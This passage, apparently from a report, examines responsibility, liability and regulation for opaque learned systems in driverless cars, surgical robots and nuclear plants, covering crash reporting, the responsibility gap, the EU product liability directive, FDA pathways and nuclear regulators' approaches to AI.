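Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to send an update. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. The amendment also removed duplicate reports and some fields on the form. NHTSA estimates that companies will now spend about 19,200 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,300.

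The longer deadline probably won't hinder investigators much, provided that companies preserve their data in the meantime. Investigators lose more because NHTSA no longer requires a report for a driver-assistance crash in which the car needs towing but none of the other conditions is met. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised this change.

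NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes other limits of the reports. Companies must file whether or not they have verified the facts, and they need not look for more information afterwards. A maker whose cars transmit data automatically may report more crashes than one that waits to hear from customers, even if its cars are safer. The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles have driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

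Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields on the crash report form confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written account of the crash. The agency still receives this information, but outside researchers may not, and these are the fields they most need to find out whether a software release causes a particular kind of crash.

A crash report is a company's description of an event, not the recording itself. Cruise's reports in 2023 showed how much that description can leave out. NHTSA can fine a company up to $27,874 a day for each violation, but only after it discovers that a report is incomplete.

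### Independent investigators

In aviation, official investigators, rather than the company, determine what happened. Under international rules, they investigate to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this work. It is separate from the agencies that regulate aircraft and cars, cannot fine anyone, and publishes its findings. American law also bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide mistakes from it.

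The NTSB investigates every civil aircraft accident in the United States but only a small number of road crashes. Its findings can be valuable even when they favour the maker, because they are more convincing than the same findings would be from the maker itself. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a crash in Texas in which a Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

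Independent investigators still need the manufacturer's help to interpret its data. The NTSB normally lets manufacturers take part in an investigation if they agree not to publish findings on their own. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation of another fatal crash, in Mountain View, California, because Tesla had released information before the board had checked it. Tesla still had to supply data, but this arrangement is awkward when only the manufacturer can decode its records.

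Aviation investigators can also trace automatic commands to rules that people wrote, an advantage that this model cannot transfer to learned systems. The flight recorders from the two 737 MAX crashes showed automatic commands repeatedly pushing the nose down, and engineers could use the written rules to explain them. If a learned controller had issued the commands, the recorders would have shown the same movements, but investigators would have had to experiment on the network to find out what triggered them.

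Britain is extending the aviation model to driverless cars. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents and reduce future risk, without deciding who is to blame. In health care, England has had an independent safety investigation body since 2023, which also avoids blame and protects what witnesses tell it. The United States has no equivalent for surgical devices. An American investigator with the NTSB's powers could collect the logs behind all the TruDi reports, sort them by software version, and check how often the position shown on screen was wrong before and after Acclarent added machine learning.

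## Who is responsible for the harm

Aviation accident investigators do not assign blame, so the public and the courts have to decide who is responsible for an injury and who should pay for it. Burton and colleagues describe two conditions for moral responsibility that go back to Aristotle. A person must have had enough control over the action, and must have known enough about what they were doing and its likely consequences. When nobody fully understands a machine, it is unclear whether anyone meets either condition.

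### The argument for a responsibility gap

In 2004 Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can harm people without anyone meeting these conditions. The argument has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine controls it through its design. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, and so passes control to the operator.
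3. A machine that learns during use changes its own behaviour, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
4. Neither of them is therefore responsible for some of the things it does, and nobody else is better placed to be.
5. Society cannot do without such machines, so the gap will remain.

The idea that a manual transfers control explains ordinary cases well. A man who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias then imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. The parents had no reason to expect the dog to gallop, and the maker never programmed it to.

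The argument is weaker for a network that its developers freeze before release. Such a network does not keep learning in the operating theatre or on the street. Its developers still cannot predict every movement, but they can estimate how often it goes wrong. Matthias dismisses this kind of evidence because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a given lift will make no errors. This sets the standard of knowledge too high. People blame drunk drivers, who know only that drinking has raised their chance of hitting someone.

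Matthias also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth is controlling a vehicle on Mars with a 20-minute signal delay and loses it in a sandstorm, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost. Responsibility gaps already exist, and learning machines could make them more common.

### Blame for taking the risk

A company knows when it is releasing a machine it cannot fully predict. Many philosophers reply to Matthias that the company is responsible for that choice, even if it had no control over the particular movement that hurt someone. Suppose a company sold a gallbladder robot after testing it only on organs in which the duct and artery do not cross, and a patient whose duct and artery did cross then died. The company would be to blame for selling the robot on that evidence, and investigators could establish this without knowing how the robot's neural network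 produced its movements.

The reply is less convincing when the risk was reasonable. If a company has good evidence that its cars kill a tenth as many people as human drivers, it is probably right to release them. Some people will still die, and it is hard to say that anyone deserves blame for those deaths. But the families can reasonably expect compensation and an explanation, and neither depends on finding someone to blame.

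Others reply that many people can share responsibility. In the gallbladder example, one team chose the training organs, a manager approved the release, the hospital did not ask about the data, and the surgeon accepted the robot's choice of tube. But each may have done too little to deserve much blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility becomes harder to assign as systems become more complex. Burton and colleagues suggest settling part of the question in advance by using the safety case to show how responsibility is divided between designer, operator and user. For example, a hospital that had agreed to check whether a robot suited its patients could not later say that this was someone else's job.

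The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that designers can build in "meaningful human control" even if nobody steers the machine from moment to moment. They set two conditions. The machine must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it ("tracking"), and at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and accept that they are responsible for its effects ("tracing").

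SRT-H would fail the tracking condition in a patient whose duct and artery cross, because its instructions distinguish the tubes only by position. The designers could correct this by training the system on crossed tubes and asking the surgeon to confirm each tube. But only tests can show whether a learned component responds to the right reasons, and tests may miss rare cases. A company could formally satisfy the tracing condition by appointing a trained supervisor who has no real chance to intervene.

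Burton and colleagues would start earlier, in the design phase. They want engineers, lawyers and people with practical experience to work through hard cases, such as whether a car may exceed the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. The group would compare its judgements about these cases with its general principles, and revise either until the two were consistent. Makers would then know more about the system and have more control over it, so they would bear more responsibility for it. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that this does not settle who is responsible for events after the design phase.

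### The moral crumple zone

When nobody has full control, blame may fall on whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a human operator may absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, and the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. Much of the blame fell on them. More recently, Arizona prosecutors charged the Tempe operator but not Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

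Some operators deserve part of the blame they receive, as the Tempe operator did for watching her phone. The conditions of control and knowledge help separate fair from unfair blame. A surgeon with half a second to stop an instrument lacks control, and one who sees a plausible but false label lacks knowledge. A surgeon who has unlimited time to check the label but approves it without looking has both.

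In 2024 the intensive care doctor Tom Lawton, the lawyer Phillip Morgan and colleagues warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI. A doctor who follows bad advice from a program such as AI Clinician may be held liable for the harm, despite not having designed the program and being unable to see how it works. Burton and colleagues describe the opposite outcome, in which the patient may have nobody to sue because the doctor relied on the program reasonably and so was not negligent. Who bears the loss can therefore depend on whether a court considers that reliance reasonable.

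### Accountability, liability and culpability

O'Sullivan and colleagues divide responsibility in robotic surgery into accountability, liability and culpability. They use "accountability" only for a system's capacity to explain its actions, which is narrower than the accountability of a person or company. Liability is about who must compensate the victim, and culpability is about who deserves punishment.

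A robot cannot be culpable because it has no free will or conscience, and under current law it cannot be liable either. According to O'Sullivan and colleagues, the manufacturer is liable for a defect in the robot, the operator for misusing it or making a medical error, and whoever maintains it for poor maintenance. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" that pay for the damage they cause. O'Sullivan and colleagues object that this could relieve manufacturers of responsibility. A robot also owns nothing, so someone else would still have to provide the money.

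One reply to Matthias is that a robot's behaviour is rarely unpredictable in the relevant sense, because it learns within a framework that its designers set. A care robot that gives 100 times the right dose of a drug is still doing the kind of job it was built for. This reply is not very persuasive, because a designer who knows that overdoses are possible may be unable to predict when one will happen. A better reply is that a robot so unpredictable that it hurts people is not safe enough, and a court can treat its unpredictability as evidence of a defect. This does not establish blame, but it gives the victim someone to claim compensation from.

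O'Sullivan and colleagues also ask why a human should stay involved, "other than to provide responsibility", if the robot can do the whole operation. They suggest that the need for someone to take responsibility might be reason enough to keep a human. But a surgeon who is there only for that reason is deliberately made a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures they had little control over.

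### One injury in an English court

In a hypothetical case in England, a robot is removing a patient's gallbladder when its vision component labels the main bile duct as the cystic duct. The surgeon approves the label, and the robot cuts the wrong duct, leaving the patient with lasting liver damage.

The patient could sue the surgeon for negligence, but she would have to prove that a competent surgeon would not have approved the label. If the picture looked convincing and the robot had a good record, she would probably lose.

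She could also sue the hospital. Under a rule called vicarious liability, the hospital would have to pay if a surgeon it employed had negligently cut the duct by hand, even if the hospital itself had done nothing wrong. But the rule applies only when someone has committed a legal wrong, and a robot cannot commit one because it is not a legal person. She would therefore have to prove the hospital was careless in choosing, maintaining or monitoring the robot. Burton and colleagues think users who follow the maker's guidance will rarely be at fault, so the victim bears the loss. They call this a liability gap.

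The remaining possible defendant is the manufacturer. To win a claim in negligence, the patient would have to prove that the company designed or tested the robot carelessly and should have foreseen the danger when it sold the robot. Compliance with official standards would count in the manufacturer's favour, as would the robot's social benefits if the company had made it as safe as it could at reasonable cost. An expert witness could not point to an error in the robot's weights, as one could in the Therac-25's code, and would have to examine how the company trained and tested the robot. The patient might still win if the training data contained no abnormal anatomy.

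Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the patient does not have to prove carelessness, but she must show that the robot was less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. One wrong cut does not prove this, since good surgeons occasionally cut the main duct too. Burton and colleagues add that the Act probably does not cover software unless it is supplied in physical form, which is a problem if an online update caused the error. The manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the defect arose after the sale, or that nobody could have discovered it given the scientific knowledge of the time.

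Causation is even harder to prove. Suppose a sound robot cuts the main duct in 3 of every 1,000 operations and one with a defective vision component does so in 5. About two of every five patients injured by the defective robot would have escaped injury with a sound one. An English court normally asks whether the defect more probably than not caused this patient's injury, and a two-in-five chance is not enough. If investigators could see why the robot cut the duct in each case, they might be able to tell which patients the defect had injured.

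### The new EU directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) addresses several of these obstacles. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December), so a robot that a hospital bought in 2025 stays under the old rules.

| What the patient must show | How opacity or the old rules obstruct her | What the directive changes |
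|---|---|---|
| The software is a product | Software without a physical form may not count | Software counts as a product |
| It is defective | She cannot see the evidence or point to an error in the weights | The maker must disclose evidence, and courts can sometimes presume a defect |
| The defect is the maker's concern | The maker can argue that it arose after the sale | This defence fails for software and updates under the maker's control |
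| The defect caused her injury | Nobody can say why the robot chose that tube | Courts can presume the link if the injury is typical of the defect |

A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets and require the company to present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand. If the company fails to disclose the required evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. Such a rule would have been useful to the families in the TruDi and Benavides cases. But the directive covers only evidence that the company has, so it does not help much if the robot recorded nothing.

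The court must also presume a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Scissors closing without a command would be an obvious malfunction, but a neat cut through the wrong tube might not count as one.

Under another presumption, if technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the court must presume what she cannot prove, provided she shows it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut this. A company that cannot explain its robot will find this difficult, so the burden of opacity shifts from the victim to the company that chose the design. This gives the company a reason to keep good records and make the robot's important decisions understandable.

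The presumption's effect depends largely on what "likely" means. If it means more probable than not, the presumption adds little in a country such as Ireland, where claimants already win by meeting that standard. It would matter more in Germany, where courts normally require greater certainty. A business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026).

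Manufacturers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, unless a member state removes this defence. Opacity alone should seldom make it succeed, because a company can discover a failure without being able to explain it. For example, a test on crossed tubes would show that a network confuses them, even if nobody knows why.

The directive also protects patients from disputes over who was most at fault. If a defect and a surgeon's mistake both contributed to an injury, the manufacturer still owes the patient the full amount, and may then seek part of it from others who are liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from the importer. No contract can take these rights away.

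### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and the law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Finland and Sweden had drafted easier conditions for the presumption about complexity. These may conflict with the directive, which generally forbids stricter or looser national rules.

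Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. The delay matters because EU law does not let an individual enforce a directive directly against a private company. An Austrian patient might have to rely on the old law, as far as judges can interpret it in line with the new rules, or seek damages from the state.

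The directive does not make hospitals liable for the robots they use. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over someone's fault, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with one of the members of the European Parliament who want new rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that members were divided over bringing the liability rules back.

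CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* notes that Northern Ireland must also adopt the new rules. The rest of the United Kingdom keeps the 1987 Act, so a patient in Belfast could soon have a much stronger claim than a patient in Bristol injured in the same way by the same model of robot.

### Britain's rules for driverless cars

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible for how a self-driving car drives. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if a company takes on that responsibility. This company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, will usually be the car's maker or the developer of its software. If the car drives dangerously or breaks traffic law, the company can be fined or lose the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds information it should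 provide, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies.

The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and has immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. They must still keep the car insured and stay fit to take over. If the car signals them to take over, the immunity lasts until the time allowed for the handover runs out. This largely removes the moral crumple zone if that time is long enough. The immunity does not protect the driver of a car like the one in the Benavides case, because a system that needs someone to watch the road cannot qualify as self-driving.

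Compensation comes from an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If a self-driving car causes an accident, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim must show that the car caused the accident but does not have to find a defect in its software. Burton and colleagues welcome this but call it an ad hoc solution, because the liability gap remains for every other kind of autonomous machine, including surgical robots.

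Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, and would allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

### The nuclear rule

Nuclear law goes furthest in separating compensation from fault. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, the Vienna Convention of 1963 and similar national laws, the operator of a plant is liable for nuclear damage even if it did nothing wrong, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless or that any equipment was defective. They generally claim only from the operator, which must have insurance or other funds to pay them. Many countries limit the total compensation. The EU directive does not apply to nuclear accidents that the conventions cover.

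If Darlington's shutdown software had failed in 1990 and released radiation, Ontario Hydro would have been liable for up to C$75 million, the limit in Canadian law at the time, even though AECL had helped develop the system. Victims would not have needed to examine the code to claim compensation. Canada has since raised the limit to C$1 billion. Japan sets no limit, and the operator of the Fukushima plant has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation since the 2011 accident. Japanese courts rejected a claim against the companies that supplied the reactors.

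Even under the nuclear rule, someone who develops cancer 15 years after a release of radiation may have to prove that the radiation caused it, which is hard because cancer is also common among people who were never exposed.

A similar rule would suit driverless taxis. Pedestrians do not choose the risk, and the company runs the whole fleet and, in cases such as Waymo, also develops the software, so the party that pays can fix the fault. A crash usually injures only a few people, so ordinary insurance could cover it without a limit on the amount. Someone would still have to decide which vehicle caused a collision, but the car's recordings can usually help.

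Surgery is a harder case because patients are already ill, and some get worse even after a perfect operation. A hospital that had to pay for every bad outcome would be paying for the disease as well as the robot's mistakes. Some countries take a middle course and compensate patients for certain injuries without requiring them to prove negligence. New Zealand covers injuries caused by treatment, unless they are a necessary or ordinary consequence of it, and Sweden covers injuries that better treatment could have avoided.

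Copying the nuclear practice of protecting suppliers from liability would also be a mistake. The hospital would pay for the robot's errors without being able to retrain it, and the manufacturer, which could, would have less reason to.

As an alternative, Burton and colleagues propose a statutory form of vicarious liability for autonomous systems in general. The law would treat the machine as if it were a person, but only to make its user liable. In the gallbladder case, a court would ask whether a surgeon who made the same cut would have been negligent. Other surgeons could answer that from the video, without knowing how the network reached its decision.

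They argue mainly from incentives. Suppose a hospital's surgeons negligently injure one patient in 1,000, and each injury costs the hospital £500,000 in claims, an average of £500 per operation. A robot that made such mistakes twice as often would cost the hospital nothing in claims, as long as staff used it properly, so the law would give the hospital a financial reason to choose the more dangerous option. Under the proposal, the robot's mistakes would cost the hospital an average of £1,000 per operation.

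The proposal would not help a patient if a competent surgeon could have made the same cut without negligence, but she would be no worse off than after an ordinary operation. If she won, the hospital could try to recover the money from the manufacturer. It would be much better placed to do so than she was, because it could look for a pattern in its records of hundreds of operations.

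## What regulators require in each setting

Liability law decides who pays after an injury, but a regulator has usually already decided, often with incomplete evidence, whether anyone may use the machine. Regulators require quite different things of surgical robots, reactors and cars, and only nuclear regulators have insisted on being able to understand how the most important software works.

### The FDA's three routes

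A company needs the FDA's permission to sell a surgical robot in the United States. The agency sorts devices into three classes by risk. Agler describes four routes to market, of which three are relevant here because the fourth is only for devices that treat rare conditions.

| Route | Type of device | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Usually moderate risk, with a similar device already on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, called the predicate |
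| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no predicate | General rules, plus special ones written for this type of device, are enough to control the risk |
| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is safe and effective, usually on evidence from clinical trials |

In 2024 the FDA authorised MIRA, a miniature robot for operations on the colon, through the De Novo route. Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System* reproduces the special rules, which require the company to test whether people can use the robot safely, summarise its clinical results on the label, and warn that nobody has evaluated the robot for treating or preventing cancer. Later robots of the same type can use MIRA as their predicate.

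For a 510(k), the new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. It may use different technology only if this raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and if data show it is as safe and effective as the predicate. This works well for a new set of scissors but is awkward for a robot that gains AI features in stages. Suppose a company sells a teleoperated robot. Its second model keeps the camera on the instrument, its third highlights the cystic duct on the screen, and its fourth cuts the duct once the surgeon approves the highlight. The company could argue that each model differs only a little from the last, even though the first had no learned component and the fourth uses one to determine where the scissors close.

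The FDA can interrupt such a sequence. Agler warns developers that adding autonomy may move a moderate-risk device into the high-risk class, where it needs premarket approval. But the reviewer still has to notice that the device now raises different questions, and its description may give little sign of this. Acclarent's TruDi, for example, showed surgeons the position of their instruments both before and after the company added machine learning. According to the file numbers on Agler's slides, Maestro and Touch Surgery Aide, which use machine learning to track instruments, both came through the 510(k) route.

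### What the recall records show

510(k) clearance does not require a company to test its device prospectively on people. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records to check whether this matters. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, including 109 recalls for errors in diagnosis or measurement. Companies began 43.4% of the 182 recalls within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

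The risk of a first recall seems to be highest in the first year. The study estimated that about 3.4% of devices had their first recall within a year, another 3.1% in the following two years, and 1.7% in the two years after that. The estimates account for the many new devices that had had little time for late recalls, which could otherwise have made early recalls look more common than they were.

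Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found weaker support for this link in a later study of 903 AI devices, 43 of which had been recalled. They estimated that missing information about clinical studies raised the recall rate by 39%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 16% reduction to a 3.5-fold increase, so the true effect could be large or nonexistent.

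Neither study looks separately at surgical robots or at opacity, and a company that looks hard for faults may recall more devices than one that doesn't. The recall records do suggest that the FDA often learns after clearance about errors that a clinical test might have revealed. Lee, Kramer and colleagues propose requiring such tests, or issuing clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. A temporary clearance would suit a learned controller, because the company would have to keep collecting evidence about the version in use. Hospitals would bear some of the cost if a clearance lapsed after they had bought the robot.

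### Whether the FDA has to understand the device

Opacity can determine whether the FDA regulates software that only advises clinicians. Agler explains that such software is exempt if it meets four conditions, including that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A program whose reasoning nobody can review therefore counts as a medical device. The exemption does not cover a robot with a camera, because software that processes medical images fails another of the conditions.

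The FDA does not generally require anyone to explain the network in a robot it regulates. The ways Agler lists to reduce the risks of autonomy are bench tests, animal and clinical studies, human factors tests, checks of precision, and validation of the algorithm. A company can do all of these with a controller that nobody can interpret. This is close to London's proposal to approve an opaque system for the tasks it has performed well in trials.

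The FDA also lets a company seek approval for retraining in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes what the company will change, how it will test the result, and what score the new version must reach. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The maker of a gallbladder robot might plan to retrain its tube-labelling network on recordings from more hospitals, and to release the new version only if it mislabels a tube in at most one operation in 1,000.

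Canada's nuclear regulator prohibited changes at Darlington because nobody could tell how far their effects would spread. A change control plan instead accepts that uncertainty and relies on repeating the tests, which is reasonable for errors common enough for the tests to catch. To meet the one-in-1,000 limit separately for patients with crossed tubes, the company would need about 3,000 error-free recordings of crossed tubes every time it retrained the network.

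### Guidance that stops short of autonomy

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what companies should submit for surgical robots. The 50-page document covers topics including delays in the control signal, the accuracy of instrument movements, software, cybersecurity, clinical data and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*).

According to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), the draft applies to teleoperated systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner and excludes autonomous robots. It also excludes robots that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, although the FDA says some of its recommendations may be relevant to both excluded groups. The boundary could be hard to apply to a robot like SRT-H, which would be both supervised and autonomous if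 a surgeon were watching it.

The FDA discussed the excluded robots at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December. FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) gives the aim as better understanding how people use these robots, to help the agency weigh benefits against risks. The planned topics included terminology, according to Medmarc, so formal rules are probably some way off. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the agency has authorised more than 50 robotic systems.

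Guidance on teleoperated surgical robots should come sooner. The FDA wants to finish it in its 2027 fiscal year, along with guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups have asked for narrower cybersecurity requirements and for answers about animal tests and simulation.

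### Autonomy on one axis, harm on the other

The FDA's clearest statement of how it might treat autonomy is in an August 2026 discussion paper about generative AI, meaning models that produce text or other new content. Its method of grading risk uses two axes and would fit surgical robots, although the paper is not about them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that one axis measures what the software does, from giving information to acting alone, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output.

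Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some examples for a grid with one axis for harm and one for autonomy. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy carries little risk. Advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to hospital carries high risk, even though it is only advice. Prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat without a doctor ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one. On this grid, a gallbladder robot that only labels the tubes would be high on the harm axis. It would move higher on the autonomy axis if it cut after the surgeon's approval, and higher still if it cut without approval.

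Neither axis measures opacity, so a program of readable rules and a neural network that did the same job would occupy the same place on the grid. That is right for judging injury to the patient, because a wrong cut does the same damage whatever caused it. But a reviewer who can read the rules may need fewer tests to reach the same confidence, so the two systems could need different amounts of evidence. Covington also points out that the paper does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes.

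The proposed testing resembles how hospitals assess doctors. A company would first test the finished device on a set of skills, including recognising its own uncertainty and staying within its intended scope, and then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes one option, shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal care without influencing it. A tube-labelling network could run this way during ordinary operations, and the company could compare its labels with what the surgeon cut. The method would work less well for SRT-H's movements, because the video would show the results of the surgeon's choices, not the robot's.

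### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The paper also discusses whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the software in one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest, but it is right that a single study provides little evidence about later versions.

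When monitoring replaces trials, patients get hurt while the evidence accumulates. Suppose surgeons normally cut the main bile duct in 3 of every 1,000 operations, and a new robot does so in 5. Even if every injury were reported, a monitoring system would need about 6,000 operations to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. By then about 30 patients would have a cut duct, 12 more than expected. Real reporting is much less complete, as the TruDi records show. Monitoring works well for catching an error that appears once in 50 operations and does little harm, but it is a poor substitute for trials when the error is rare and serious.

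FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* suggests that the FDA could make the changes to reviews before sale under its existing powers, but might need a new law for the monitoring. The FDA stresses on its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it is not proposing a change in policy. For now, companies must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions after a device goes on sale, and the FDA can act if the reports reveal a problem.

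### Permission to run a nuclear site

A nuclear regulator licenses the operator of a site, whereas the FDA authorises a product and leaves its use to hospitals. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to each site licence. The operator must have a safety case, classify every modification by its importance to safety, and get ONR's agreement when ONR requires it. Replacing or retraining a learned component would be a modification. The operator must also record and investigate incidents, and it reviews the safety of the whole site about every ten years.

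How well ONR needs to understand a system depends on what the system does. For software that shuts down a reactor, assessors expect evidence of careful development and an independent examination of the finished program. They are also reluctant to accept claims that a single software-based system fails less often than about once in 10,000 demands, however well its developers worked. A learned component could not pass the kind of inspection Darlington's software went through. ONR can accept much less evidence for a program that sorts maintenance records.

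In September 2024 ONR, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a joint paper on AI. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* reports that the paper's approach is to manage AI according to the consequences of failure and the system's level of autonomy. The FDA proposed nearly the same two factors two years later. A briefing for the World Institute for Nuclear Security, WINS (2024), lists the paper's topics, in order, as existing engineering principles for safety and security, human factors, the system's architecture, its management over time, and documentation.

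CNSC, ONR and NRC (2024) state that their paper represents neither requirements nor guidance. The same month, the NRC held a workshop on whether its existing rules suit AI. The workshop was part of a series meant to prepare NRC staff for safety reviews of future applications, according to the agency's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*. The International Atomic Energy Agency writes safety standards that countries can adopt, but it does not license plants.

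### Britain's trials of nuclear AI

ONR has gone furthest in testing what an argument for nuclear AI would look like. It uses regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use together before anyone installs it. The first, with the Environment Agency in 2023, considered two cases. ONR's *End of project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot* (2023) describes them as a robot working in a glovebox (a sealed cabinet for handling dangerous material) and AI used to support or challenge claims that a structure is sound.

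The participants drew up mock safety, security and environmental cases and examined four topics in depth for each use. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reports one conclusion, that companies should state clearly what AI offers compared with conventional technology. This is demanding in a nuclear plant because, if conventional software can do the job, the operator has to explain why it chose something harder to assess.

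In May, ONR (2026) announced the results of a second project, which lasted seven months and covered computer vision and data classification. Participants included Sellafield, Rolls-Royce Submarines and the University of York. In *Regulatory sandboxing accelerating safe and secure deployment of artificial intelligence*, ONR cautions that the findings come from discussions of two particular applications and that its partners had time for only limited input. The consultancy Adelard has also helped ONR with two research reports, one on an AI safety framework and the other on a route map for regulating AI.

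A sandbox can show companies what evidence to collect, but it does not produce the evidence or grant permission. ONR wrote in a funding proposal that there were only limited examples of AI in active use at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety-related functions. It is therefore unknown how the regulator would respond to a strong application for an important learned component.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

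Cars have the widest range of rules. The UN regulation of June 2026 uses the European system of type approval, in which an authority must approve a model before the company can sell it. The company needs a safety management system and a safety case, in which it argues that the car drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. The authority audits the management system, checks the argument and can test the car on a track and on the road. Once the car is on sale, the company must monitor it, report serious incidents and submit regular summaries.

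The authority has to understand the argument in the safety case, but not each decision the car makes. It may reject a safety case that leaves a hazard unexplained. An end-to-end network could in principle pass, although its makers would have fewer intermediate results to use as evidence.

The regulation falls under a 1958 agreement, under which new rules take effect about six months after the UN notifies members, unless more than a fifth of them object. It should therefore apply from early 2027. The United States and China belong instead to a parallel 1998 agreement, which leaves each country to write common rules into its own law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires a separate authorisation in addition to type approval.

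An authority assessing a driverless car has to accept a combination of simulation, injury rates, hazard analysis and limited road tests, and then monitor the results, because the safety case cannot depend on counting deaths. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, or one per 250 million miles at an average of 25 miles an hour. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 750 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate, nearly three times the total distance Waymo's driverless cars have covered.

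### American and Chinese rules for cars

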